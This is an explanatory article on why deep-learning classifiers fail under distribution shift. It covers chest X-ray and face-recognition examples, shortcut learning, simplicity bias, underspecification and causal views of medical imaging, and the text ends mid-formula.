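# Why deep-learning systems fail on inputs unlike their training data, with evidence from medical imaging and face recognition

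## What it means for an input to lie outside the training data

Deep learning is a way of making software from examples rather than hand-written rules. A neural network is a large formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers give it example inputs with the right answers, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the network's outputs mostly match those answers. Hospitals use such networks to read scans, and police forces use them to search for faces. A network that makes few errors on new images from the same source as its training examples can make many more on images from somewhere else.

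*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) describes a network of a standard design, DenseNet-121, trained on chest X-rays from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The network scores each X-ray for 14 findings and flags a finding when its score passes a cut-off. Among NIH patients kept out of training, it flagged 42% of the X-rays with edema, which is fluid in the lungs. At Stanford Hospital, with the same cut-off, it flagged one of 121 X-rays with edema (0.8%).

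The network was unchanged, but the Stanford data differed from the NIH data in several ways. Where the records give age and view, the Stanford patients had a median age of 62, compared with 48 at NIH, and 84% of their X-rays were anteroposterior (the beam entered through the chest and left through the back), compared with 38% at NIH. About 17% of the Stanford images showed edema, compared with 2% at NIH. Software had extracted the NIH labels from radiologists' written reports, while panels of three or five radiologists had agreed on the Stanford labels.

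### Training, and what a test set measures

Engineers call this kind of training supervised learning because every example comes with its answer. An example is a pair (x, y), where x is an image and y is its label, say 1 for edema and 0 for no edema. The network f turns x into a score f(x) between 0 and 1, and a loss function ℓ turns the score and the label into a penalty. The usual loss for yes-or-no labels is cross-entropy, which gives a penalty of −log f(x) when y is 1 and −log(1 − f(x)) when y is 0. For an X-ray with edema, a score of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.11, and a score of 0.1 gives a penalty of 2.3. Chapagai and colleagues used this loss and gave each edema case eight times the weight because edema was rare.

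Training looks for weights that make the average loss over the n training examples small:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The software takes a small batch of examples, calculates for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times.

A low average on the training examples proves little by itself, since a large network can simply memorise them. What a hospital wants to know is the loss on the next patient. Statisticians describe the source of patients as a probability distribution P over pairs (x, y), the training distribution, which fixes how often each sort of image turns up and with which label. The expected loss under P is the average over everything that this source could produce:

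R(f, P) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) from P

Nobody can calculate this number exactly, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* points out, because nobody knows P. Researchers estimate it by setting aside a random part of the data, training on the rest, and averaging the loss over the part they set aside. Each test example comes from P and had no influence on f, so its expected loss is exactly R(f, P), and the average has the same expected value. More examples make the estimate more precise. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, Hoeffding's inequality puts the error rate on 10,000 independent test examples within 1.4 percentage points of the true rate, with 95% probability. In medicine, researchers have to split the data by patient, as NIH did, because two X-rays of the same person are far from independent.

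All of this assumes that training items and future test items come from the same fixed distribution, an assumption Zhu (2019) makes at the start of *Some Statistical Learning Theory*. Splitting a collection at random makes the assumption true by construction, as Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, because the training and test sets share whatever peculiarities the collection has.

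When the network is used at a hospital whose patients follow another distribution, Q, the quantity of interest becomes R(f, Q), but the calculation above did not involve Q. Suppose a network gets one type of image wrong every time and errs on 5% of all others. If that type makes up 1% of P and 60% of Q, the test at the first hospital will accurately measure an error rate of about 6% on P, but the error rate at the second hospital will be 62%.

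Predicting the loss under Q without labels from Q requires some assumption about how Q differs from P. In a textbook example, a classifier sorts pictures of cats and dogs, and all the labels are swapped while the pictures stay the same. A method that looks only at the pictures cannot detect the change, yet a classifier that was right 95% of the time is now right 5% of the time. At the other extreme, *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) notes that no model can generalise to a test distribution that bears no resemblance to the training distribution. Practical work falls between these extremes and has to start from a guess about what kind of change has taken place.

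### The kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution P and the distribution Q that a system encounters in use. The joint distribution of images x and labels y equals both P(x)P(y|x) and P(y)P(x|y), and the kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the correct answer for any given input does not. This happens when a hospital buys a new scanner with different contrast, or when a face recognition system trained on sharp portraits receives grainy stills from a shop camera. The shift can still cause errors because the network only approximates the relation between image and answer, and training corrected that approximation only where there were training examples.

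A change of prevalence, or label shift, alters P(y) but not how each class looks. In face recognition, this happens when a phone is stolen, because nearly all attempts to unlock it used to come from its owner and most now come from someone else. In medical imaging, the odds of edema were about 1 to 44 at NIH and about 1 to 5 at Stanford, roughly nine times higher, though other things changed as well. Suppose a model whose probabilities were right at NIH gives an X-ray a 0.5 probability of edema. If prevalence were the only difference, by Bayes' rule the right probability for the same X-ray at Stanford would be 0.9. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) warns that cut-offs tuned at one prevalence may be wrong at another, and that accuracy, one of the most popular measures in the field, itself depends on prevalence.

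Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), meaning that the right answer for the same input has changed. For example, when doctors revise the criteria for a diagnosis, an image that used to count as healthy can count as diseased. Similarly, if a shop uses a face-based age check to decide who may buy alcohol and the legal age rises from 18 to 21, customers aged 18 to 20 should now be refused. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) treats concept shift as the hardest case because what the network learned is now wrong, and making the new images resemble the old ones will not correct it.

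Sometimes the mix of subgroups changes. The average error is the sum of each group's error weighted by its share of the population. Suppose a face system errs on 2% of one group and 20% of another. Its overall error is 2.9% with a 95 to 5 mix and 11% with an even mix, even though the error within each group is the same. In medicine the change can be severe. *Dive into Deep Learning (2021)* describes a start-up that developed a blood test for a disease of older men, using blood from patients for the sick group and from students for the healthy one. Telling these two groups apart would have been easy, but nearly useless for telling a sick older man from a healthy one.

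Finally, the input may belong to a class the system has no answer for. A scan reader with 14 outputs has none for a disease that first appears in a pandemic. A face search compares one image, the probe, with a database of known faces, the gallery, and the person in the probe may not be in the gallery. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) observes that most research on out-of-distribution detection deals with this case, where the right response is to decline to answer, and less of it deals with changed inputs.

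When a model moves between hospitals, several of these shifts occur together, as in the Stanford example, and they are hard to tell apart from the model's outputs. If the model suddenly flags twice as many patients, the disease may have become more common or the hospital may have a new scanner. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) addresses this problem, noting that the two causes can alter the outputs in similar ways and that the usual correction for one fails when the other is present.

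### How far outside is outside?

Strictly, in-distribution and out-of-distribution describe where an image came from. A single image is only more or less probable under P. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) illustrates this with pictures whose brightness changes step by step. At one step, accuracy has dropped by about 13%, but the classifier still gets more than 80% of the pictures right. There is no natural step at which to start calling the pictures out-of-distribution.

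People also can't reliably judge by eye whether an image resembles the training data. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained a network to identify which of four large public collections, from Boston, Stanford, NIH and Spain, a chest X-ray came from, and it did so almost perfectly. A person would see ordinary chest X-rays in all four, but differences in equipment, processing and patients leave traces that a network can detect. Separate evidence is needed to show whether a diagnostic network relies on these traces as a shortcut that works only where it was trained.

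### Sensitivity, specificity, threshold and AUC

To turn a network's score into a decision, somebody must pick a threshold and flag every image that scores at or above it. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients the system flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it does not flag. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. The counts below are invented, with 100 patients in each column.

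| Score | Hospital A, edema | Hospital A, no edema | Hospital B, edema | Hospital B, no edema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 or more | 80 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 15 | 30 | 80 | 10 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 5 | 60 | 15 | 30 |
| below 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 60 |

With the threshold at 0.6, hospital A gets a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Hospital B gets a sensitivity of zero, because every score there is one band lower. Yet the network ranks B's patients as well as A's. AUC measures this ranking as the probability that a random patient with the disease scores higher than a random patient without it, counting a tie within a band as half. The AUC is 0.89 at both hospitals, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Hospital B could match A's results by lowering its threshold to 0.4, if it had enough labelled cases to identify that threshold.

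Something close to this happened at Stanford, where the AUC for edema fell moderately, from 0.91 to 0.83, but sensitivity fell almost to zero. Prevalence alone cannot explain the drop in sensitivity, which is measured only on patients who have edema. If edema had looked the same at both hospitals, the network would have detected about the same share of cases however common it was. Either the images of edema were different, or the Stanford radiologists defined edema differently.

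A classifier's output scores can also drift upwards on unfamiliar inputs. *NeuroPlast*, a paper on a new component for medical-image networks, trained a pneumonia classifier on X-rays of children in Guangzhou and tested it on images from Qatar and Bangladesh. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 79.5%. The AUC was still 0.949 and sensitivity was 99.4%, but specificity was only 59.4%, which means the classifier wrongly flagged pneumonia in about four in ten healthy people.

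### Internal and external validation

Internal validation tests a model on held-out data from the sites that supplied its training data, which estimates R(f, P). External validation tests it on data from other sites, which estimates R(f, Q) for one particular Q.

Results on held-out images from the training collection can be a poor guide even for choosing among networks. Rafferty and Rajan trained seven designs on the NIH collection. DenseNet161 had the highest average AUC of the seven on held-out NIH images, 0.921, but the lowest on the Spanish collection, 0.723. ConvNeXt-B had the lowest on the NIH images, 0.869, but scored 0.873 on the Spanish collection.

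Results on images from another hospital also need careful interpretation. On Stanford images the same DenseNet161 scored 0.516, barely better than chance. Chapagai and colleagues also trained on NIH images and tested on Stanford images, using a smaller network of the same family, and their average AUC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824. The two studies covered different findings and different views, and one took its Stanford labels from reports while the other took them from panels of radiologists. It isn't clear which of these differences matters most, but the change of hospital alone can hardly explain such a wide gap between the two results.

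The choice of labels can change the measured result. In *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification*, Chandrashekar, Goethert and colleagues (2025) took a network trained at a Boston hospital and tested it on X-rays of military veterans, 93% of them men. For 12 of 14 labels, the change in AUC was no larger than chance could explain. The largest fall was for a widened outline of the heart and central chest, from 0.727 to 0.519, using labels that one program took from radiology reports. With labels from a second program, the AUC for the same network and the same veterans was 0.600. The second program found the condition in 7,466 studies, while the first found it in 33,970.

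A model can score higher on an external test than on the internal one. The average AUC of Chapagai and colleagues' DenseNet over ten findings rose from 0.829 at NIH to 0.893 at two hospitals in Hanoi, an increase they attributed to cleaner labels. A hospital that had seen only the Hanoi figures would have had no reason to expect the poor result on edema at Stanford.

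## How training settles on features that stop working elsewhere

A good score on held-out images does not show which features a network uses. To demonstrate this, Geirhos and colleagues trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement. When the position no longer depended on the shape, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to use the object's position instead of its shape.

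Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into four nested sets. For the task of telling white stars from white moons, the largest set contains every possible rule, including useless ones such as answering "star" whenever the image has a white pixel. Within it are the rules that fit the training images, some of which fail on any new image. A smaller set contains the rules that also work on new images from the same source. These include judging by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. The innermost set contains the intended solution, here shape, which still works when sizes and positions change. Shortcuts are the rules that work on new images from the same source but fail when the images change.

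The three rules give the same answer for every image that can occur under the training distribution P, so they have the same expected loss R(f, P) and the same score on any held-out test set drawn from P, however large. A star at the top left would distinguish the shape rule from the position rule, but such an image has probability zero under P. The training loss is also an average over images from P, so it can't favour shape over position. The Gradient's *Shortcuts* points out that we therefore have no reason to expect a network to choose shape.

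When several features predict the training labels equally well, the design of the network, the loss function and the procedure that adjusts the weights determine which one the network learns. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have learned the position shortcut, because it applies the same pattern detectors all over the image.

### A lesion and a scanner mark

In the stars and moons example, the shortcut and the intended rule score equally well on the training distribution. A shortcut can also score better than the intended rule, in which case training favors it. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a disease. A visible lesion agrees with the label 80% of the time, meaning that it is present in 80% of sick patients and absent in 80% of healthy ones. A mark that one scanner prints on its images agrees with the label 95% of the time, perhaps because the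 hospital sends its sickest patients to that scanner. Among patients with the same label, lesion and mark are independent. The expected counts for 1,000 scans are as follows.

| | Mark agrees with label | Mark disagrees with label |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion agrees with label | 760 | 40 |
| Lesion disagrees with label | 190 | 10 |

Let L be +1 if the lesion is visible and −1 if it isn't, let M be the same for the mark, and let y be +1 for disease and −1 for health. Bayes' rule gives the log-odds of disease:

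ln [P(y = +1 | L, M) / P(y = −1 | L, M)] = L ln(0.80/0.20) + M ln(0.95/0.05) = 1.39 L + 2.94 M

The best rule predicts disease when this sum is positive. Because 2.94 is larger than 1.39, the sum always has the same sign as M, so the prediction depends only on the mark. This rule is best at the training hospital because the lesion and the mark point to different answers in 230 of the scans in the table, and the mark is right in 190 of those.

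The rule that follows the mark is 95% accurate at the training hospital. At a hospital where the mark is as common among healthy patients as among sick ones, the rule is 50% accurate. At one where the mark agrees with the label only 5% of the time, it is 5% accurate. A rule that used the lesion alone would be 80% accurate at all three hospitals, but a developer who had only the training hospital's data would reject it because it is 15 percentage points less accurate there.

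More scans from the same hospital would not help. If a model gives each scan the score aL + bM and training minimises cross-entropy, the average loss is:

0.76 ln(1 + e^−(a+b)) + 0.01 ln(1 + e^(a+b)) + 0.19 ln(1 + e^−(b−a)) + 0.04 ln(1 + e^(b−a))

The sum of the two terms in a + b is smallest when e^(a+b) = 0.76/0.01 = 76, and the sum of the two terms in b − a is smallest when e^(b−a) = 0.19/0.04 = 4.75. Solving for the weights gives a = 1.39 and b = 2.94 again. The number of scans does not appear in the calculation, so more scans in the same proportions would give the same weights. In a real sample the proportions differ slightly from these, but the difference tends to shrink as the sample grows. The standard error of each weight is about 0.18 with 1,000 scans and 0.006 with a million.

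If half the training scans came from the hospital where the mark is uninformative, the mark would agree with the label in 72.5% of the full training set. Its weight would fall to 0.97, and the lesion would determine every prediction.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "structural failure" for cases where the best rule on the training distribution is a bad rule elsewhere. Its example is a skin-cancer network that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink may have reflected things the doctors knew that the photograph did not show, in which case a network that ignored it would have scored lower on the training distribution.

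### Simplicity bias

This explanation does not apply when the intended feature is always right, because the shortcut then adds no information. Yet Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that networks trained to recognise hair colour in celebrity photographs still learn to rely on shortcuts, even though the visible hair colour is enough to determine the label "blond".

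One candidate explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple rules. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured simplicity by counting the straight pieces in the best boundary between two classes. The boundary has one piece if one class lies above zero on some scale and the other below it, and four pieces if the classes alternate along the scale in five bands.

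In one of Shah and colleagues' artificial datasets, one feature needed a single cut to separate the two classes and each of the others needed four. Every feature was enough on its own to determine the label. After training, they replaced the values of chosen features with random draws, which broke the link to the label, and measured how well the network still ranked the two classes. They used the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure related to AUC for which chance was also 0.5 here. Randomising the simple feature reduced the score from 1.0 to 0.5, but randomising all the complex features left it at 1.0, even when there were 249 of them. When the simple feature was absent, the networks reached 100% accuracy with the same number of examples, so they were able to learn the complex ones.

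The same thing happened with images. Each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle, and a zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard designs, including the DenseNet-121 that Chapagai and colleagues used for chest X-rays, relied only on the digit. Randomising the vehicles made no difference, although one design could tell them apart with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

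Networks can rely on a simple feature even when it predicts less accurately than more complex ones, unlike in the lesion example, where the mark was the better predictor. When Shah and colleagues made the simple feature right only 95% of the time and kept the complex ones perfect, small networks still used only the simple feature. The networks got about 5% of new cases wrong, all of which they could have gotten right by using the complex features.

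It is less certain how far this applies to real images. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that the misleading features in real datasets are the simple ones, and *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that earlier measures of the bias depend on carefully controlled datasets. The best-known evidence from photographs is a 2019 experiment with images that combined the outline of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Networks more often classified these images by texture, while people more often used shape. Many researchers took this to mean that networks hardly use shape.

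Later work disputes that reading. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed shape, texture and colour in turn instead of setting them against each other. They found that convolutional networks relied mainly on local shape, while medical-imaging models relied more on colour. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) adds that images with conflicting cues show which cue determines a network's answer, and that the network may still encode shape when texture determines it. Shah and colleagues' data, on which networks ignored complex features entirely, may therefore be an extreme case.

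Researchers also disagree about where the bias comes from. Many attribute it to stochastic gradient descent, the usual batch-by-batch training procedure. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) cites studies of untrained networks, in which the network's design alone can account for the bias, and points to a common component, the ReLU, which passes positive numbers on and turns negative ones into zero. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats learning as minimising the combined length of two descriptions, one of the rule and one of the labels that the rule leaves unexplained. A more complicated rule is then preferred only if it shortens the second description by more than it lengthens the first.

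### Margins and early training

Networks also use shortcuts when the intended feature is just as simple. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied tasks in which the intended features always gave the right answer, a linear boundary could separate the classes, and the shortcut was only partly reliable. Classifiers still used the shortcut, and the paper identified two causes.

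The geometric cause is that a classifier can separate the training examples with smaller weights if it uses the background as well as shape. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. When a linear boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent eventually approaches the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that put every training example at least 1 unit on the correct side. Suppose most cows in the training photographs stand on grass and most camels on sand. Separating all the animals by shape takes large weights, and Nagarajan and colleagues found that the size grows with the number of examples, probably because larger collections contain more odd-looking animals. Separating only the few cows on sand and camels on grass by shape takes much smaller weights. The max-margin classifier therefore relies on the background for most of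 the animals and uses just enough shape to get the exceptions right.

If r is the size of the weights needed for the exceptions divided by the size needed for all the animals, and the background is coded as +1 or −1, the background's weight w satisfies:

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

When r is 0.04, the background's weight w is at least 0.6. Moving a cow from grass to sand lowers its score by at least 1.2, so any cow that had cleared the boundary by 1 unit is now misclassified. As r approaches 1, the upper limit on w falls to zero and the classifier ignores the background.

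The statistical cause is that training stops after a finite time. At the start, all examples have roughly the same loss, so each weight moves according to how well its feature agrees with the label on average. If the background agrees with the label with probability p, its weight moves in proportion to 2p − 1, which is 0.9 for p = 0.95 and zero for p = 0.5. Later steps could reverse this effect, but they get smaller as the loss falls. In the cases that Nagarajan and colleagues analysed, the influence of the background relative to shape declines roughly as 1/ln t, where t is training time. At that rate, the influence that remains after 1,000 units of time is not halved until 1,000,000 units.

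To isolate the statistical cause in neural networks, the researchers made two copies of a set of images and added an artificial feature that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. They then duplicated the agreeing images until they outnumbered the disagreeing ones ten to one. Duplicating images does not change the geometry of the data, but networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the added feature.

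In other tests, the loss of accuracy was large. A ResNet, another standard image network, lost at least 10% when the colour of a line added to each image matched the class in training but not in testing. It lost at least 20% on cats and dogs when most training pictures were bluish and all test pictures were greenish, even though the tint was not correlated with the label. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism explains all such failures.

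Puli and colleagues showed that a model doesn't need spare capacity to come to rely on a shortcut. They trained a linear model with 300 features on 1,000 examples. One feature always matched the label. Another, the shortcut, matched it only 90% of the time, but its values were ten times as large, so a small weight on it had a big effect. The rest were noise. The model classified every training example correctly, using the shortcut for most of them and memorising the noise in the exceptions. On new data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, accuracy fell below 40%, with about 90% on the examples where the shortcut still matched and about 30% on the rest. They attribute this to training's tendency towards the max-margin classifier, and they found the same dependence on shortcuts in neural networks.

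The theorems of Nagarajan and Puli concern linear classifiers. LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed a two-layer ReLU network in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026). In their task, the intended rule is whether two inputs differ, and neither input alone reveals anything about the label. The shortcut is a third input that usually matches the label. They proved that the network learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. Once it classifies most examples correctly by a safe margin, those examples contribute little to further adjustments, so the network barely learns the intended rule. As the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut holds and 0% where it doesn't. This happens even with about as much data as would be enough to learn the intended rule if there were no shortcut.

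The theorem requires the share of exceptions in the training data to shrink towards zero. LaBonte and Muthukumar report preliminary evidence that when this share stays constant, the network eventually learns the intended rule too, but keeps the shortcut. A theorem in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives the same order of learning under a different approximation, the neural tangent kernel, which treats training as nearly linear in the weights. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that every part of the image networks it examined contributed to the shortcut. Layers near the input mostly encoded the shortcut, while deeper layers mostly lost the intended feature.

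### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues found that networks trained in the same way on the same data often fail in different ways. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that score about equally well on held-out data but behave differently on inputs unlike the training data.

They illustrate the idea with an epidemic. Early on, the number of infected people grows at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how many days a person stays infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate only this difference, so they can't distinguish a β of 0.5 and a D of 5 from a β of 0.4 and a D of 10, which both give growth of 0.3 a day. But in the standard model of an epidemic, the share of people infected at the peak is 23% in the first case and 40% in the second.

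To test for this in image recognition, D'Amour and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 network 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The runs differed only in the random seed, which sets things like the starting weights. The team also made 30 versions of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection. They tested all 80 networks on artificially degraded photographs and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

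| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet test | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The spread in accuracy between ResNet-50 training runs was more than twenty times as large on pixelated images as on the standard test. A run's score on the standard test did not reliably predict its performance on degraded images. On ObjectNet, the runs had similar accuracy but made different errors. Two ResNet-50 runs gave different answers for 51% of the ObjectNet images, compared with 25% for standard images of the same kinds of object.

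The medical results support the same conclusion, but more weakly. Ten versions of a network for diabetic eye disease differed more in AUC on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test (one-sided p = 0.007, with 287 images from the new camera). Ten versions of a skin-condition network differed in accuracy on one of the darker skin types by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03), but the variation on the other types was consistent with chance. D'Amour and colleagues describe these results as exploratory.

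Random seeds can also affect how strongly a model depends on a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. They measured how closely each version's associations between gender and occupation followed the actual share of women in each job. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, while scores on the task stayed between 0.87 and 0.90.

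More recent medical studies support the general finding but suggest a limit to it. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, found that equally good models disagreed about individual patients across several medical tasks. Models with more capacity disagreed less because they were more accurate. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) warns that if two training runs of the same design can differ significantly, a significant difference between two designs may also be due to the random seed.

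A developer can look for underspecification by retraining with new seeds and comparing the results on unusual images. But retraining would not expose the scanner mark, because with enough data every run would arrive at nearly the same weights. Agreement between runs therefore does not prove that a network uses the intended feature.

### The objection that a shortcut depends on what people intended

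Position separated stars from moons in every image the network had seen, so it can seem unfair to call its use of position a mistake only because people intended it to use shape. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a shortcut as reliance on spurious features instead of relevant ones, but which features are relevant depends on the task. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal definition.

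A correlation can be stable and useful for prediction even when neither variable causes the other, so a lack of causation is not enough to define a shortcut. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which are correlated because both depend on the moon.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines spurious features by comparing the training and deployment distributions rather than by intention. A feature is spurious if it adds information about the label beyond what the core feature provides during training, but adds none during deployment. This definition covers the scanner mark at a hospital where the mark is uninformative, but not at the hospital where its relationship to the label is reversed, because a reversed mark still carries information. It also excludes the experiments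 in which the intended feature predicted the label perfectly, because no other feature could add information even during training.

A shortcut, defined broadly enough to cover all these cases, is a rule that works on the training distribution P but fails on some other distribution Q because an incidental correlation no longer holds. People can measure the failure once they have chosen Q, and that choice depends on where they mean to use the system. The scanner mark matters more to a company that sells its software to a hundred hospitals than to a hospital that will use the software only on its own patients, at least until that hospital replaces the scanner.

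## What causal knowledge adds, and how far its absence explains the failures

The strength of each correlation at one hospital can be measured from its training data, but those data aren't enough to determine which correlations will hold elsewhere. For that, a person has to know what produces them. For instance, a disease changes how the lungs look, while hospital policy determines which patients go to which scanner. Some researchers see the lack of this causal knowledge as a root cause of the failures and have tried to supply it during training.

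### Observing and intervening

Suppose a hospital has a fixed X-ray machine and a portable one. Of 1,000 patients, 200 are bedridden, and 60% of these have pneumonia, compared with 5% of the rest. The hospital uses the portable machine for 90% of the bedridden patients and 10% of the others. With these invented figures, 112 of the 260 patients X-rayed on the portable machine have pneumonia (43%), as do 48 of the 740 X-rayed on the fixed one (6%). A network can therefore improve its predictions by recognising images from the portable machine.

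Now the hospital scraps the fixed machine and X-rays everybody with the portable one. This gives nobody pneumonia, so the share of patients with pneumonia among those on the portable machine falls to 16%, the share in the whole hospital. Statisticians write the 43% as P(y | m), the probability of disease y given that we observe machine m. They write the 16% as P(y | do(m)), the probability of disease when somebody sets the machine to m for everyone. If b stands for whether the patient is bedridden, then:

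P(y | m) = Σ P(y | b) P(b | m)

P(y | do(m)) = Σ P(y | b) P(b)

Both sums run over the two values of b. The first uses the share of bedridden patients among those on machine m, and the second uses their share among all patients. Being bedridden is a confounder because it influences both the choice of machine and the risk of pneumonia, which makes them correlate.

Ordinary training estimates P(y | m), the probability of pneumonia given the machine used. Calculating P(y | do(m)), the probability of pneumonia if we set the machine ourselves, also requires knowing that the machine does not cause pneumonia and that being bedridden affects both. A causal model contains this information. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) explains that such a model specifies how the variables are distributed now and how they would be distributed after any intervention.

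### The causal graph of a scan

A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. In the graph of a scan, arrows run from the patient's age and general health to the disease, and from the patient's condition to the choice of scanner. The disease alters the anatomy, and the anatomy and the scanner produce the image. The arrow to the label comes from the disease if the label is a biopsy result, and from the image if the label is an outline that a radiologist draws on the scan.

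The disease and the image are therefore connected in two ways. The disease changes the anatomy, which changes the image. The patient's condition also influences both the disease and which scanner is used, and the scanner affects the image. Training uses whatever predicts the label, so it draws on both connections. A scanner mark like the one in the lesion-and-mark example could come to predict disease through the second.

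Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, link each kind of distribution shift to a part of this graph.

| Part of the graph | What may differ at another hospital | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Age, sex, diet, genetics | Population shift |
| Disease | Balance of sick and healthy people | Prevalence shift |
| Disease to anatomy | How the disease shows in the body | Manifestation shift |
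| Anatomy to image | Scanner, resolution, contrast, protocol | Acquisition shift |
| Image to label | Labelling rules, experience of the labellers | Annotation shift |

The link from disease to anatomy is the most likely to hold at a new hospital because it rests on biology, though it changes if one hospital sees patients at a later stage of the disease. The link from anatomy to image changes with the equipment. The link from patient to scanner depends on local practice, and can change when a hospital buys new equipment or changes its rota.

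The way researchers collect images can also create correlations that do not exist in any hospital. Castro and colleagues warn that this can happen when inclusion in a dataset depends on both the image and the diagnosis. Suppose an archive keeps a scan only if the patient has a tumour or a metal implant, and the two are unrelated in the population. Every patient in the archive without an implant then has a tumour, so a network could learn to treat the absence of an implant as a sign of a tumour.

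### Predicting a cause from its effect

Castro and colleagues determine the causal direction of a task by asking whether digitally editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. Editing a photograph of a mole would not change the result of a biopsy, so a network that predicts the result from the photograph is predicting a cause from its effect, which researchers call an anticausal task. Editing a brain scan would change the outline a radiologist draws around a tumour, so predicting the outline is a causal task.

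When a network is used at a new hospital, it matters whether the disease causes the image's features or the image determines the label. Suppose half the training images show a certain shadow, and the label is positive for 80% of images with the shadow and 20% of those without it. At the new hospital, only 26% of images show the shadow. If the labels are biopsy results and only the prevalence has changed, then 10% of the new patients have the disease, and by Bayes' rule the probability of disease given the shadow is 31%. If radiologists assign the labels by looking at the images, and they label them the same way at both hospitals, the probability of a positive label given the shadow is still 80%. The training data and the new hospital's unlabelled images are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which probability is correct.

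For many collections of chest X-rays, even the causal direction between image and label is unclear. Castro and colleagues point out that labels taken from radiologists' reports, like those at NIH, may reflect blood tests and other information as well as the image.

Much of machine learning may fall into the safer of these two cases. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues suggest that ordinary training works so well on photographs because people chose the labels by looking at them, and people elsewhere would choose the same labels. Their example of a harder case is an X-ray whose label comes from a biopsy.

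### Learning what stays the same

If two hospitals assign their machines differently, comparing their data can reveal which correlations vary. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that researchers usually shuffle data from all sources together, which destroys this information. Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), treats each source as a separate "environment".

They illustrate the problem with a quantity Y that has one cause, X₁, and one effect, X₂. Y equals X₁ plus noise, and X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1. X₁ and the noise in Y both have variance σ², which differs between environments. The best linear prediction of Y from both features is:

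X₁/(σ² + 1) + X₂ σ²/(σ² + 1)

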